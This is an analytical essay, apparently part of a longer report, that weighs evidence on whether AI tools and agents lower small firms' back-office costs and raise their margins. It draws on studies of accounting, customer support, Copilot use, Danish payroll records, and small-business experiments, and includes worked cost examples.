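New technology, such as the telephone in Coase's example, can lower both the cost of dealing with outsiders and the cost of managing a firm. Firms should shrink if the first cost falls by more, and grow if the second does. It is similarly uncertain whether AI agents will make firms shrink or grow.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents could do much of the work that makes markets expensive, including learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. An agent can request many quotes at once and keep negotiating for weeks because its time costs little. It could also draw on experience from many deals, which would give an occasional buyer "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor".

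Using an agent to find cheaper parts should matter more to small firms than to large ones, which already have purchasing departments. Suppose the $1 million firm spends $300,000 a year on parts. If an agent finds them 2 percent cheaper, the firm saves $6,000, or 0.6 points of margin before the cost of the tool. In the illustrative firm, the cashable saving on the whole back office was only slightly larger, at 0.8 points. However, wholesalers give bigger discounts for bigger orders, and an agent can't change that.

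Shahidi and colleagues also describe ways the benefit could disappear. If every plumber's agent asks twenty wholesalers for a quote, the wholesalers may stop answering or start charging. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare. An agent supplied by an online marketplace may steer buyers towards the marketplace's preferred products. The chapter is mostly about consumers and consists of predictions, so we can't tell from it how large these effects will be.

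Cheaper market transactions may also move back-office work out of the firm altogether. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, set out the choice for legal work, and the same formula fits bookkeeping. Doing the work internally has a fixed annual cost *F* and a cost *c* for each unit (a different *c* from the cashable share above). An outside supplier charges *p* per unit. If *p* is greater than *c*, the firm should do the work itself only when its annual volume is at least

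*q*\* = *F* / (*p* − *c*).

The plumbing company has 150 transactions a month, or 1,800 a year. The costs here are hypothetical.

| | Fixed cost, in-house | Cost per transaction, in-house | Bookkeeper's price | Threshold | Cheaper choice at 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $3,600 | $2.50 | $4.00 | 2,400 | Bookkeeper |
| Only the company uses AI | $3,000 | $1.00 | $4.00 | 1,000 | In-house |
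| Both use AI | $3,000 | $1.00 | $2.00 | 3,000 | Bookkeeper |

The company starts by paying a bookkeeper $7,200 a year. When it gets AI, it has reason to bring the work in-house, at an annual cost of $4,800. When the bookkeeper then cuts the price to $3,600 a year, the company has reason to send the work back out. Even if the company never does the work in-house, the option limits what the bookkeeper can charge, because at any price above about $2.67 per transaction the company would spend less by doing the work itself.

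Earlier technology seems to have moved work to outside suppliers. *Technological Change and Domestic Outsourcing* (Bergeaud, Malgouyres and colleagues, 2025) studied the spread of broadband across France in the 2000s. Firms that got broadband spent more on outsourcing and employed people in fewer occupations, while non-core jobs became concentrated in specialist subcontractors. Broadband mainly made work easier to outsource, but AI can also do the work, so its effect could be different.

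Some early evidence on AI comes from American legal services. Zhang and colleagues found no clear shift of lawyers towards client companies after 2022. About 29 percent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal-services industry in 2024, almost the same share as in 2019. Individuals, however, represented themselves more often. Excluding prisoners' petitions, 16.8 percent of federal civil cases had a self-represented party in the 2025 fiscal year, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent.

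A plumber who works alone may have more in common with those individuals than with a company that has a legal department. Some sole owners will probably use AI to replace a bookkeeper. Others will use it for work they never did before, such as chasing small debts, just as some people who now represent themselves would otherwise have dropped their cases. This new work could bring in money without replacing existing work.

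AI may also favour large firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that many of the limits on a firm's size come from people's limited ability to share information and supervise others. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and copy an improvement across a whole company. A national plumbing chain might then manage a hundred branches as easily as an owner manages seven plumbers. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that some industries will move towards larger firms and others towards smaller ones, depending on how quickly knowledge in the field goes out of date.

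### Who keeps the gain when rivals buy the same tool?

So far, only the illustrative firm has bought the tool. If its competitors buy it too, they can afford to charge less. The table assumes that competition lowers prices by 0.5 percent, the same as the firm's original gain, and that the firm does the same amount of work in each case.

| | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
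| Nobody buys the tool | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 10.0% |
| Only this firm buys it | $1,000,000 | $105,000 | 10.5% |
| Everybody buys it | $995,000 | $100,000 | 10.1% |
| Only the rivals buy it | $995,000 | $95,000 | 9.5% |
| Everybody buys it, but this firm has no cashable saving | $995,000 | $92,000 | 9.2% |

When every firm buys the tool, customers get nearly all of the gain. The firm is still better off buying it, because its margin would otherwise fall to 9.5 percent. A firm with one salaried office manager does worst when its larger rivals can each cut a clerk's job, because it has to match their prices but can't save as much. In this example, it would do better not to buy the tool.

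Computers seem to have followed this pattern. In *Productivity without Profit?*, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996) analysed the IT spending of 370 large firms and found that IT had raised productivity and created substantial value for consumers, but had not produced unusually high profits. They considered these findings consistent because competition can pass the benefit on to customers. Small firms in local trades may face less competition than those large firms did, so they could keep more of the gain.

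Prices may also take years to adjust. A plumber quoting for a new boiler considers the parts, the labour and what rivals charge, and a cheaper monthly payroll run doesn't change the cost of that job. Savings on fixed costs affect prices mainly by making it easier to start or expand a business. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) argues that generative AI does this, because the cost of hiring specialists is hardest on new firms. Employees who were put off starting a business by the paperwork could then become competitors.

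Suppliers don't always lower their prices when AI improves. The largest American law firms reported 13 percent more revenue in 2025 with almost no increase in billable hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. They say the most price-sensitive work may move to cheaper suppliers, leaving the firms with clients who will pay more for the remaining work. They add that much of this movement began before generative AI. If routine bookkeeping also moves from accountants to cheaper suppliers, a small firm could pay less for its monthly accounts and more for tax advice.

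Employees may keep some of the gain too. An office manager who has learned to supervise the agents is harder to replace and could ask for more money. On a salary of $48,000, a 5 percent rise costs $2,400, nearly half of the illustrative firm's $5,000 gain. Staff can also benefit without a pay rise if they use the saved time to take breaks or leave on time.

The software maker can take a share of the savings by raising its fee. The tool in the example saves $8,000 in cash and costs $3,000. If the fee rose to $6,000, the firm would still come out ahead, but its margin gain would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 points. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to hold prices down because software costs almost nothing to copy. But they also see upward pressure on prices, because an agent may work better when it uses more computing power.

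A firm that can't easily switch software may also have to accept a higher fee, and this is likely true of accounting software. AI has made it much easier for firms to write their own software, but *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) concludes that companies will mostly continue to buy regulated standard applications and the systems that hold their essential records. A plumbing company could have an AI agent write a small program for pricing jobs, but it would be less likely to replace the accounting software it relies on for tax returns. The seller of that software therefore has more room to raise the price of the AI agents built into it.

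## What has been measured in accounting and other office work?

To use the margin formula, a firm needs to know how much time a tool saves and how much of that saved time reduces its costs. Researchers have measured the time saved in accounting practices, customer support and large offices. They know much less about the effect on costs, for which the main evidence is Danish pay records. None of these studies measured small firms' profit margins.

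*Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, is the study closest to a small firm's back office. Choi and Xie worked with a San Francisco company that makes accounting software. The software uses language models to categorise transactions and process documents, and accountants review the results, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*.

### Accountants with and without AI

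Choi and Xie combined a survey of accountants, the accounting records of small and mid-sized firms, and an experiment. News reports often don't distinguish between the three sets of results, although they come from different people and support different conclusions.

| Difference for AI users | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 55% more clients supported a week | Survey of 277 accountants | Accountants' own reports |
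| 21% more billable hours | Survey | Accountants' own reports |
| 8.5 percentage points less of the week on data entry | Survey | Accountants' own reports |
| Books closed 7.5 days sooner | Records of 79 firms | Calendar days after the month ends |
| 12% more ledger detail | Records | Number of different accounts in use |
| Faster, more accurate categorising | Experiment | Performance on set tasks |

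The accountants in the survey described three consecutive working weeks, including the clients they saw, the hours they billed and the time spent on each kind of task, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. They were an unusual group, since nine of them worked for the partner company and almost all the others used its software, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a commentary on the first version of the study. About a tenth used AI every day and another tenth had never tried it, as MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports.

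CFO Brew's *Accountants are benefitting from AI* notes that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly between AI users and non-users. The 55 percent figure apparently reflects AI users working on more of their clients in any given week. An accountant with 30 clients might deal with ten of them in a week without AI and fifteen or sixteen with it. Those clients may get quicker answers, but the practice earns more only if they pay for the extra attention.

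The time saved on data entry is also too small to explain the other differences. Extensive users of AI saved about three and a half hours of a 40-hour week, enough to take on about 9 percent more clients if they spent as much time on each as before. For an accountant who already bills more than 17 hours a week, a 21 percent increase in billable hours would take more time than was saved on data entry.

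AI may have saved time on other tasks too. But busy accountants also have more reason to try AI, and comparing users with non-users can't separate the two explanations. Choi and Xie acknowledge this problem in the study's registration, writing that the accounting firms "are selecting to use AI".

The accounting records, which cover more than 200,000 transactions, are more objective than the survey but have the same problem. Accountants needed an average of about two weeks plus 7.6 days to close each month's books, so the commentary reports a 35 percent reduction, from 21.6 days to 14.1.

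These are calendar days, so they don't measure hours worked. Part of a slow close is waiting for a client to find a receipt or explain a payment. Clients who answer quickly may also be happy for their accountant to try new software.

Ledger detail is the number of accounts a firm sorts its transactions into, so a 12 percent increase might mean 56 accounts instead of 50. A plumber who sees fuel, repairs and insurance separately knows more about the cost of the vans than one who sees a single total. But software that scattered similar receipts across three overlapping accounts would also raise the number while making the books worse.

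### Who checks the doubtful entries?

The partner's software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. CFO Dive reports that experienced accountants stepped in more often when a score was low, while less experienced ones sometimes relied on doubtful suggestions or underused good ones, and gained less. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, junior staff were more likely to accept a suggestion at face value even when the software had flagged it as uncertain.

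Experience also affected which tasks accountants gave to the AI. An accountant with one standard deviation more experience used it 6 percent more for categorising transactions and 3 percent less for accruals, which are entries for income or costs that belong to a different month from the payment. The differences are small but make sense, because a wrong category is usually easy to spot, while an accrual can depend on a contract the software doesn't have.

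In the earlier example of document checking, the office manager caught ten of every eleven errors. But in a firm without an accountant, an office manager who learned bookkeeping on the job may behave more like the junior accountants, and the saving would then be smaller or disappear.

Of the three parts of the study, only the experiment can show that AI caused a difference. In their first registration, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, Choi and Xie (2024) described the whole project as a randomised controlled trial. By April 2025 they were relying mainly on the partner company's data and had moved the random assignment to a separate experiment in which accountants worked on set tasks. In the updated registration, they planned to include 50 accountants with AI and 50 without. In a pilot, those with AI finished faster and categorised more accurately.

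Choi and Xie have since revised the study, which Benchek and colleagues cite with the date 2026. The newer abstract omits the 55 percent figure and describes the differences between users and non-users as associations. It adds that in the experiment, AI improved accuracy on average, but relying on what Choi and Xie call "non-consensus" recommendations could raise the risk of error. MIT Sloan similarly reports that accountants tended to follow the software even when it suggested diverging categories for an uncertain transaction.

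The surveys date from November 2024 and March 2025, so they cover models that were far weaker at bookkeeping than today's. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but people may check their work less carefully.

### What would the accountant's client gain?

Accountants save most of the time in this study, so the effect on a client firm's margin depends on what its accountant does with that time. Suppose the ten-person plumbing company, which has revenue of $1.5 million, spends 1.2 percent of that revenue, or $18,000 a year, on outside accounting.

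| What the accountant does | Annual bill | Change in the client's operating margin |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the bill by 8.5% | $16,470 | +0.10 points |
| Charges the same as before | $18,000 | None |
| Bills the same clients for 21% more hours | $21,780 | −0.25 points |

The last case is plausible because AI users reported more billable hours without significantly more clients, and clients presumably paid for at least some of those hours. The company might get useful tax advice for the extra $3,780, but its accounting costs would still have risen because its accountant became more productive. If the company pays a fixed monthly fee, the second case is more likely, at least until it asks for a lower price.

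Getting the accounts earlier could also help. If a mistake in the price list costs the company $400 a week and the monthly accounts reveal it, finding it 7.5 days sooner saves about $430. That adds 0.03 percentage points to the year's margin, and the gain recurs only if there is another mistake to find. A firm close to running out of cash could gain much more from an early warning.

Choi and Xie had planned to examine whether AI produces accounting information that improves a firm's operations, for example by making its future cash flow easier to predict. Neither version's abstract reports a result on this or on clients' profits.

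If the company employs its own bookkeeper, any saving stays in the firm. Saving three and a half hours a week at the trade's average of $24.37 an hour would save about $4,400 a year, or 0.3 points of margin. This assumes that the bookkeeper works full time, saves as much time as the heaviest AI users in the survey, and is paid for that many fewer hours.

### Customer support, where output is easy to count

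Accounting output is hard to count because one client's books may take ten times as long as another's. In customer support, however, employers already record how many problems each person solves. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such records in *Generative AI at Work* to study an AI assistant that suggested replies to support staff as they chatted with customers. The employer introduced the assistant in phases, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with staff who were still waiting for it.

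*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review, reports that the study covered 5,179 people, that customers' mood improved and that fewer staff left. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) summarises the productivity gain as 14 percent on average and up to 34 percent for novices. The most skilled staff gained little. With a 14 percent rise in problems solved per hour, a problem that used to take 20 minutes takes about 17 and a half.

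This is probably because the assistant passed on the best staff's habits to everyone else. In Choi and Xie's study, however, experienced accountants gained more. This may be because new support workers mainly need a good answer, which the AI supplies, while junior accountants have to judge whether the AI's answer is right, which takes experience they lack. Back-office work in a small firm involves a lot of checking, so the 34 percent gain for novice support workers is a poor guide to what an untrained clerk would achieve.

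That study first appeared in 2023, and the assistant is now several generations old. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports more mixed results from a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Support staff with AI identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher customer ratings. But the experiment detected no fall in the number of customers who had to get in touch again, and it found signs that the tool disrupted the best performers' routines.

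Repeat contacts matter for costs because the total workload is the number of chats times their average length. An employer with thousands of support staff can schedule fewer shifts when chats get shorter, but a firm with one office manager can't.

### Email, meetings and documents at 66 large firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary office work, in which people switch between tasks all day. Microsoft and 66 large firms ran a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers between September 2023 and October 2024. Half the workers received Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs, and could choose whether to use it for six months. Data from the programs showed how both groups spent their time.

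| Per week | Average before | Effect of offering Copilot | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours on email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hours in video meetings | 5.2 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Email conversations answered | 13.6 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Documents completed | 0.8 | No clear change | No clear change |

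The 1.3-hour estimate compares everyone the firms offered Copilot with everyone else. Dillon and colleagues got the 3.6-hour estimate by attributing the whole difference to people who became regular users because of the offer, meaning that they used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The ratio of the two estimates implies that these people were about 36 percent of those offered Copilot. Occasional users probably saved some time too, in which case 3.6 hours is too high for the regular users. The 1.3-hour estimate is more useful to an owner deciding whether to buy the tool for all staff, because some of them will hardly open it.

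People answered about as many emails as before, so they did not save time by ignoring messages. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), an earlier report on the experiment, found somewhat faster replies, but in the later analysis the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Regular users gained nearly four hours a week of email-free time in blocks of at least 30 minutes.

Almost a quarter of the email time saved fell outside working hours. For salaried employees, that saving means more free time but has no direct effect on the employer's accounts.

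Meetings did not get shorter, even though people used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email on their own, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Participants with more such colleagues did not change their habits significantly more, but on average only 37 percent of their close colleagues had access. The owner of a ten-person firm could give everyone the tool on the same day and cancel a regular meeting, but the experiment could not test the effect of doing so.

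How much people used Copilot depended heavily on their employer. At one firm, workers used it in an average of 6 percent of weeks, and at another in 75 percent. The employer explained about a quarter of the variation in use, twice as much as workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. Training or management may be the reason, but Dillon and colleagues had no data on either.

The experiment did not directly measure productivity or profit. Microsoft sells Copilot, and its marketing staff recruited the firms, which were all large and keen to be early users. The results are for Copilot in its first year, before it could carry out long tasks by itself.

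### What happened to pay and hours in Denmark?

If time savings lower what employers pay, payroll records should eventually show it. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official monthly records of their earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including accounting and office clerical work. The paper compares how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

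Two years later they found no difference in earnings, hours or hourly wages, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. Employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces. Danish employers can hire and fire fairly easily, and most of these workers negotiate their pay every year, so rigid labour rules are unlikely to explain the lack of effect.

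Workers did report benefits. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a company version and offered training, 28 percent of workers used one daily and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. But 85 percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 30 percent spent more time on the task they had sped up, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks.

AI also created work. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17 percent of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Of the new AI-related tasks across the 11 occupations, 35 percent involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and another 26 percent involved fitting AI into existing work. A small firm faces the same tasks when it sets up an agent, and usually only the owner or office manager is available to do them.

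*The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization*, a review by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, puts more weight on breaks. It concludes that workers seem to take the time saved mainly as leisure on the job and as time for tasks that AI doesn't affect, not as higher output or pay. The employer's wage bill stays the same whether workers use the time for breaks or other tasks. Surveys probably undercount breaks, since few people like to admit that they finish early.

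The Danish result is still compatible with some savings. An earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put the average time saved at 3 percent. If employers had turned half of that into fewer paid hours, hours would have fallen by 1.5 percent, which the 2026 estimates can't rule out. Even the 2025 version's tighter limit of 1 percent would allow a third of the time saved to have become fewer paid hours. The records do rule out a large average cut in office payroll by the end of 2024.

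They also can't show whether employers became more profitable. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they did not estimate effects on revenue or profit.

### Older office automation, and the missing trials of agents

Firms automated office work long before chatbots, often with robotic process automation, which repeats fixed steps such as copying figures from one screen to another. CFO Dive mentions data entry and reconciliation as common uses. Independent studies of how this automation affected profits are hard to find, and sellers rarely support the returns they advertise with a comparison group.

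The slowdown that Hitt, Wu and Zhou found shortly after companies installed ERP software is a better guide, although ERP is a much bigger change than a new invoice tool. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that firms adopting AI may be at a similar stage, already paying for training and reorganisation but not yet seeing the return. If they are right, studies of the first two years underestimate the eventual gain. But this argument can be used to excuse any disappointing result, so it needs support from later data.

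Those data should cover agents, because an agent can take over a task that a chatbot would only help a person do. Some randomised trials of agents exist, but the one in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) concerned rules for signing in to company computer systems, which have little to do with invoices. No published trial from 2026 appears to have randomly assigned a bookkeeping agent to some offices and then measured staff hours. This year's tests, such as the one by Benchek and colleagues, measure accuracy rather than staff time.

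### From one task to a whole job

Across these studies, the effect is smaller when the measure is broader. The support staff solved 14 percent more problems an hour, on a task that made up most of their job. Offering people Copilot cut their email time by 11 percent, which is about 3 percent of a 40-hour week. The Danish workers saved about 3 percent of their time, with no visible effect on their employers' wage bills.

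Time savings are small mainly because people use AI for only a small part of the week. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports on an American survey in which people in information services used generative AI for 14.0 percent of their working hours and said it saved them 2.6 percent of their hours. People in leisure, accommodation and other services used it for 2.3 percent of their hours and said it saved them 0.6 percent, or about a quarter of an hour a week. Across industries, each extra hour of use went with about ten more minutes saved. These are people's own estimates, but the ratio is close to the gain in customer support.

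An agent could break that link because nobody has to sit with it while it works. If it reconciles the bank account overnight and the office manager spends 20 minutes on the exceptions, the time saved depends on how long the job used to take, not on how long anyone uses the tool. The share of the week spent on such jobs then limits the saving. An office manager who spends ten hours of a 40-hour week on documents and saves 60 percent of that time would save six hours, which is less than one working day. That is 15 percent of the week, five times the average in the Danish survey.

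## Do small firms earn more when they are given AI or back-office help?

The most direct evidence comes from randomised experiments that compare the revenue or profit of small firms given help with that of firms given none. In experiments with AI workshops, AI advice and human specialists, some of the firms given help earned more. But none of the finished experiments gave firms an AI system to do their bookkeeping, and most of the gains seem to have come from new products and customers rather than cheaper paperwork.

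### Startups that learned where to use AI

Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, report an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups in an online programme at the business school INSEAD. Every startup received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for using them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

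The two groups differed only in a weekly one-hour workshop. Buteau's summary of the paper, titled *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, reports that 260 startups studied standard business methods, while the other 255 studied companies that had reorganised their work around AI. One of those companies automates the collection of customer payments. In *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, Nielsen writes that the old process took eight steps, with clerks carrying information between a spreadsheet, QuickBooks, a bank's website and email. AI now handles the whole sequence, and people deal only with the exceptions.

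Both groups had the same tools, so the experiment measured the value of knowing where to use AI rather than of having it. Over about ten weeks, the startups that saw the AI examples found 44 percent more uses for it, an average of 8.8 versus 6.1. They completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times that of the other group.

The revenue figure is less reliable than it looks, because the largest gains were at the 90th percentile and above. Suppose that in a group of 100 startups, 65 earn nothing, 25 earn $1,000 each and ten earn $5,000 each, for a total of $75,000. If the top ten earned $11,750 each instead, the total would be $142,500, or 1.9 times as much, even though the other 90 earned the same as before. The actual gains were somewhat broader, since more of the startups found customers. The paper's abstract gives no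 margin of error for the revenue figure, but it is probably wide because so much of the gain was at the top.

The experiment's registration, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), also lists the amount of revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes are the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months. The progress index includes whether a startup has any revenue. The researchers planned to cap extreme financial figures, which limits how much one or two unusually successful startups can affect the results.

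The abstract doesn't report profit. It says that the treated startups wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the others and no more labour, which suggests that they expected to grow cheaply. But according to the registration, these measures record what founders expected to need, not what they spent. The startups also had about $25,000 each in free credits and partner tools, whereas an ordinary firm would have to pay for its AI use.

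Little of this was back-office automation. The additional uses were mainly in product development and strategy, although Buteau says the treated startups also used AI more for business operations such as automating workflows. One startup in field services, the industry that includes plumbing, replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a sequence of AI modules. A ten-person plumbing company might want to do something similar, but this is a single example with no separate figure for the effect on profit.

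Buteau also estimates that each additional AI use raised revenue by 26 percent, which compounds to the same 1.9-fold difference over the 2.7 extra uses. The estimate assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of uses. It also counts a use in product design the same as one in bookkeeping, so a plumbing company can't expect 26 percent more revenue from automating supplier invoices.

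The startups had a median team size of four and were still working out what to sell. Only about a third had any revenue when the programme began. A startup with little revenue can double it by launching a product a month earlier, but an established plumbing company whose plumbers are fully booked can't.

### Kenyan owners with an AI adviser

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI in much more ordinary businesses. Their experiment included 640 Kenyan owners of fast-food stalls, poultry farms, internet cafés and similar firms. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

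About half of the owners got free use of a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The rest got a business guide, which almost nobody seems to have used, since only one owner in the whole experiment mentioned it when describing changes to the business. Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners four times over the next two months about their weekly and monthly revenue and profit, and 97 percent answered all four surveys. The researchers combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much firms differ from one another.

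| Owners | Effect on the index | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | – |
| Stronger half before the experiment | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | +15% |
| Weaker half before the experiment | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |

The average effect was too small to distinguish from zero, and a stricter cap on extreme values moved it to −0.01. Converted roughly using the percentages in the table, the interval for all owners runs from a loss of about 5 percent to a gain of about 13 percent, which rules out a large average gain but not a modest one. The interval for the stronger half also includes zero. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10 percent for weaker firms and says that stronger ones "may have benefited by over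 15%".

The stronger and weaker halves of owners asked about similar topics and received similar advice, an average of nearly 24 suggestions each, but they acted on different parts of it. Among weaker owners, 39 percent of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners more often made changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This analysis was exploratory, so the difference in what owners acted on is a plausible explanation for the gap between the two halves rather than a tested one.

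Such generic advice can cost a firm money. Suppose a car wash charges $5, spends $4 on each car and washes 100 cars a week, for a weekly profit of $100. If the owner cuts the price by 10 percent, the profit on each car falls from $1 to 50 cents. The business then has to wash 200 cars a week to earn the same $100, and even then its margin falls from 20 to 11 percent.

An AI agent takes over some of the owner's work, whereas AI advice adds to it. If a plumber asks an AI adviser what to do about customers who pay late, it may suggest taking deposits, shortening the payment terms, offering a discount for early payment or refusing credit. The plumber then has to choose one and put it into practice, and the wrong choice could drive customers away. An agent that checks which invoices are overdue and drafts the reminders leaves the plumber much less to decide.

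Judgement still matters when an owner approves payments or settles exceptions, so weaker owners could also get less out of an agent. But the Kenyan losses came from business decisions that bookkeeping software wouldn't normally make. Otis and colleagues also found no clear change in any of the specific practices they had expected the adviser to work through. The experiment is therefore a good reason for caution about letting AI choose a firm's prices, but provides little evidence about letting it reconcile a bank account.

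### Nigerian firms with a paid specialist

A Nigerian experiment that did not involve AI comes closer to testing what happens when someone else does the work. In *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur*, Anderson and McKenzie (2022) compared different ways of bringing finance and marketing skills into small firms. McKenzie's account for the World Bank, *Teach a man to fish and maybe he'll catch something*, describes 753 firms with 2 to 15 workers in Lagos and Abuja. They averaged about $1,000 a month in profit, and none already had someone other than the owner doing both its accounts and its marketing. The researchers randomly divided the firms into five groups of about 150, one of which received no help.

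| Help | What the firm received | Cost per firm | Result over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours online and 12 days in a classroom | $2,000 | No clear effect |
| Consulting | 88 hours of individual advice | $4,000 | Higher sales, profit and employment |
| Hiring | A subsidy for a full-time accounting or marketing employee | $2,000 | Better marketing, unclear effect on profit |
| Outsourcing | A subsidy for an outside specialist, about one day a week | $2,000 | Higher sales, profit and employment |

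In the second year, outsourcing raised profit by an estimated $98 a month, or about a tenth. The subsidies averaged $1,315 per firm, so the extra profit would cover them in a little over 13 months. The subsidies had ended by the second year, but firms had kept at least a third of the specialists from the hiring and outsourcing groups at their own expense.

These estimates are less precise than planned because delays in the government programme kept the study from reaching its target of 2,000 firms. The increase in profit from outsourcing was statistically significant, but the results for hiring were compatible with either an equally large gain or none. The effect on margins is also uncertain because sales rose too. If profit grew by about 10 percent, margins improved only if sales grew by less than that.

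VoxDev's *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success* (2021) explains that trainers and consultants largely tell owners how to do things, while a hired or outsourced specialist carries out the tasks. Outsourcing worked better than training for the same money, which suggests that doing a job for busy owners can help them more than teaching them to do it. Consulting cost twice as much but also raised profit, so advice can work when an experienced person spends 88 hours fitting it to one firm.

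However, the experiment provides very little evidence about bookkeeping. UT Austin News' *Reached Your Entrepreneurial Limit?* (2022) reports that 80 percent of the owners offered hiring or outsourcing chose a specialist in marketing and selling. The two groups had about 300 firms in total, so at most about 60 could have chosen accounting, or roughly 30 in each group. Owners also picked the specialty themselves, so comparing firms that chose accounting with those that chose marketing would not be a randomized comparison.

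The higher profits came mainly from new products and better online marketing. The largest changes were in practices such as setting up a website or a Facebook page. The $98 a month therefore mostly reflects help with selling, and an owner can't use it to predict the return on AI bookkeeping.

The owners could have handed over their accounts at a heavily subsidised price, but most preferred to get more customers. Anderson's explanation was that "If you don't have money coming in, then you don't have a business". A firm with a full order book might choose differently, because it needs the owner's time more than another customer. So might a firm in a country where tax and payroll rules create more paperwork.

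Firms in the consulting group earned more, and better accounting may be part of the reason. According to a summary by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that promotes such experiments, consultants had relatively more effect than the specialists on finance practices, such as tracking money in and out and preparing income statements. But the consultants also advised on staff, operations and marketing, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better accounts.

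### Does better bookkeeping raise profit by itself?

Bookkeeping help could raise profit by freeing time, which the owner then sells or stops paying for, or by giving the owner better information. Accounting courses test the effect of better information, because they take up the owner's time instead of freeing it.

The most encouraging result comes from South Africa, where Anderson, Chandy and Zia (2018), in *Pathways to Profits*, randomly assigned small firms to a course in marketing, a course in finance or no course. Both courses raised profits by similar amounts. Firms whose owners took the marketing course grew and sold more, while those whose owners took the finance course mainly cut costs. Lower costs on the same sales mean a higher margin, so this is some of the best evidence that knowing a firm's figures can improve its margin.

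AI bookkeeping might not have the same effect. An owner who learns to work out the cost of each product has a reason to look at the figures, but an AI agent can produce the same table every month for an owner who never opens it. Many owners don't keep up the habit even after training. PEDL, a programme that funds research on firms in poorer countries, notes that standard record-keeping training has usually had limited success, especially in the long term. Automation is more attractive as a result, because the records no longer depend on the owner's discipline, but somebody still has to act on them.

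PEDL describes an experiment with shops in Nairobi and Mombasa that tests an app for recording sales and stock. The registration, *Data-Driven Learning and Firm Performance*, lists sales revenue and profit among the outcomes, so the experiment could show whether easier record-keeping increases profit.

Chicago Booth's *Smartphone apps can give startups big boost* describes an experiment in Rwanda with an app that analyses a firm's data. According to the researchers, the higher profits far outweighed the costs. The app was designed for marketing decisions and didn't reduce paperwork, so it probably helped firms sell more, like the dashboard that Berman and Israeli studied.

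The British government's Help to Grow: Digital scheme offered small firms up to £5,000 off approved software, including accounting packages, but so few firms used it that the government closed it in early 2023, after about a year. Any eligible firm could apply, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group for measuring the scheme's effect on profit. An earlier British programme, Business Basics, funded randomised trials, but these mainly tested ways to persuade small firms to adopt existing technology and management methods, rather than whether firms earned more after adopting them.

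Low take-up was a problem in Nigeria too. VoxDev reports that in a follow-up experiment there, giving firms information about the quality of accounting and marketing providers changed which ones they preferred but did not get them to buy. Cheap AI subscriptions remove much of the cost of trying a service, but an owner who has never paid for bookkeeping may still not see its value.

There is some evidence that better financial information raises profit, but almost none on what happens when someone else takes over an owner's bookkeeping. A clean test would offer one group of firms a bookkeeper or a bookkeeping agent, with no option to choose a marketer, and would record what the owners did with the time this freed.

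### AI trials that have not reported yet

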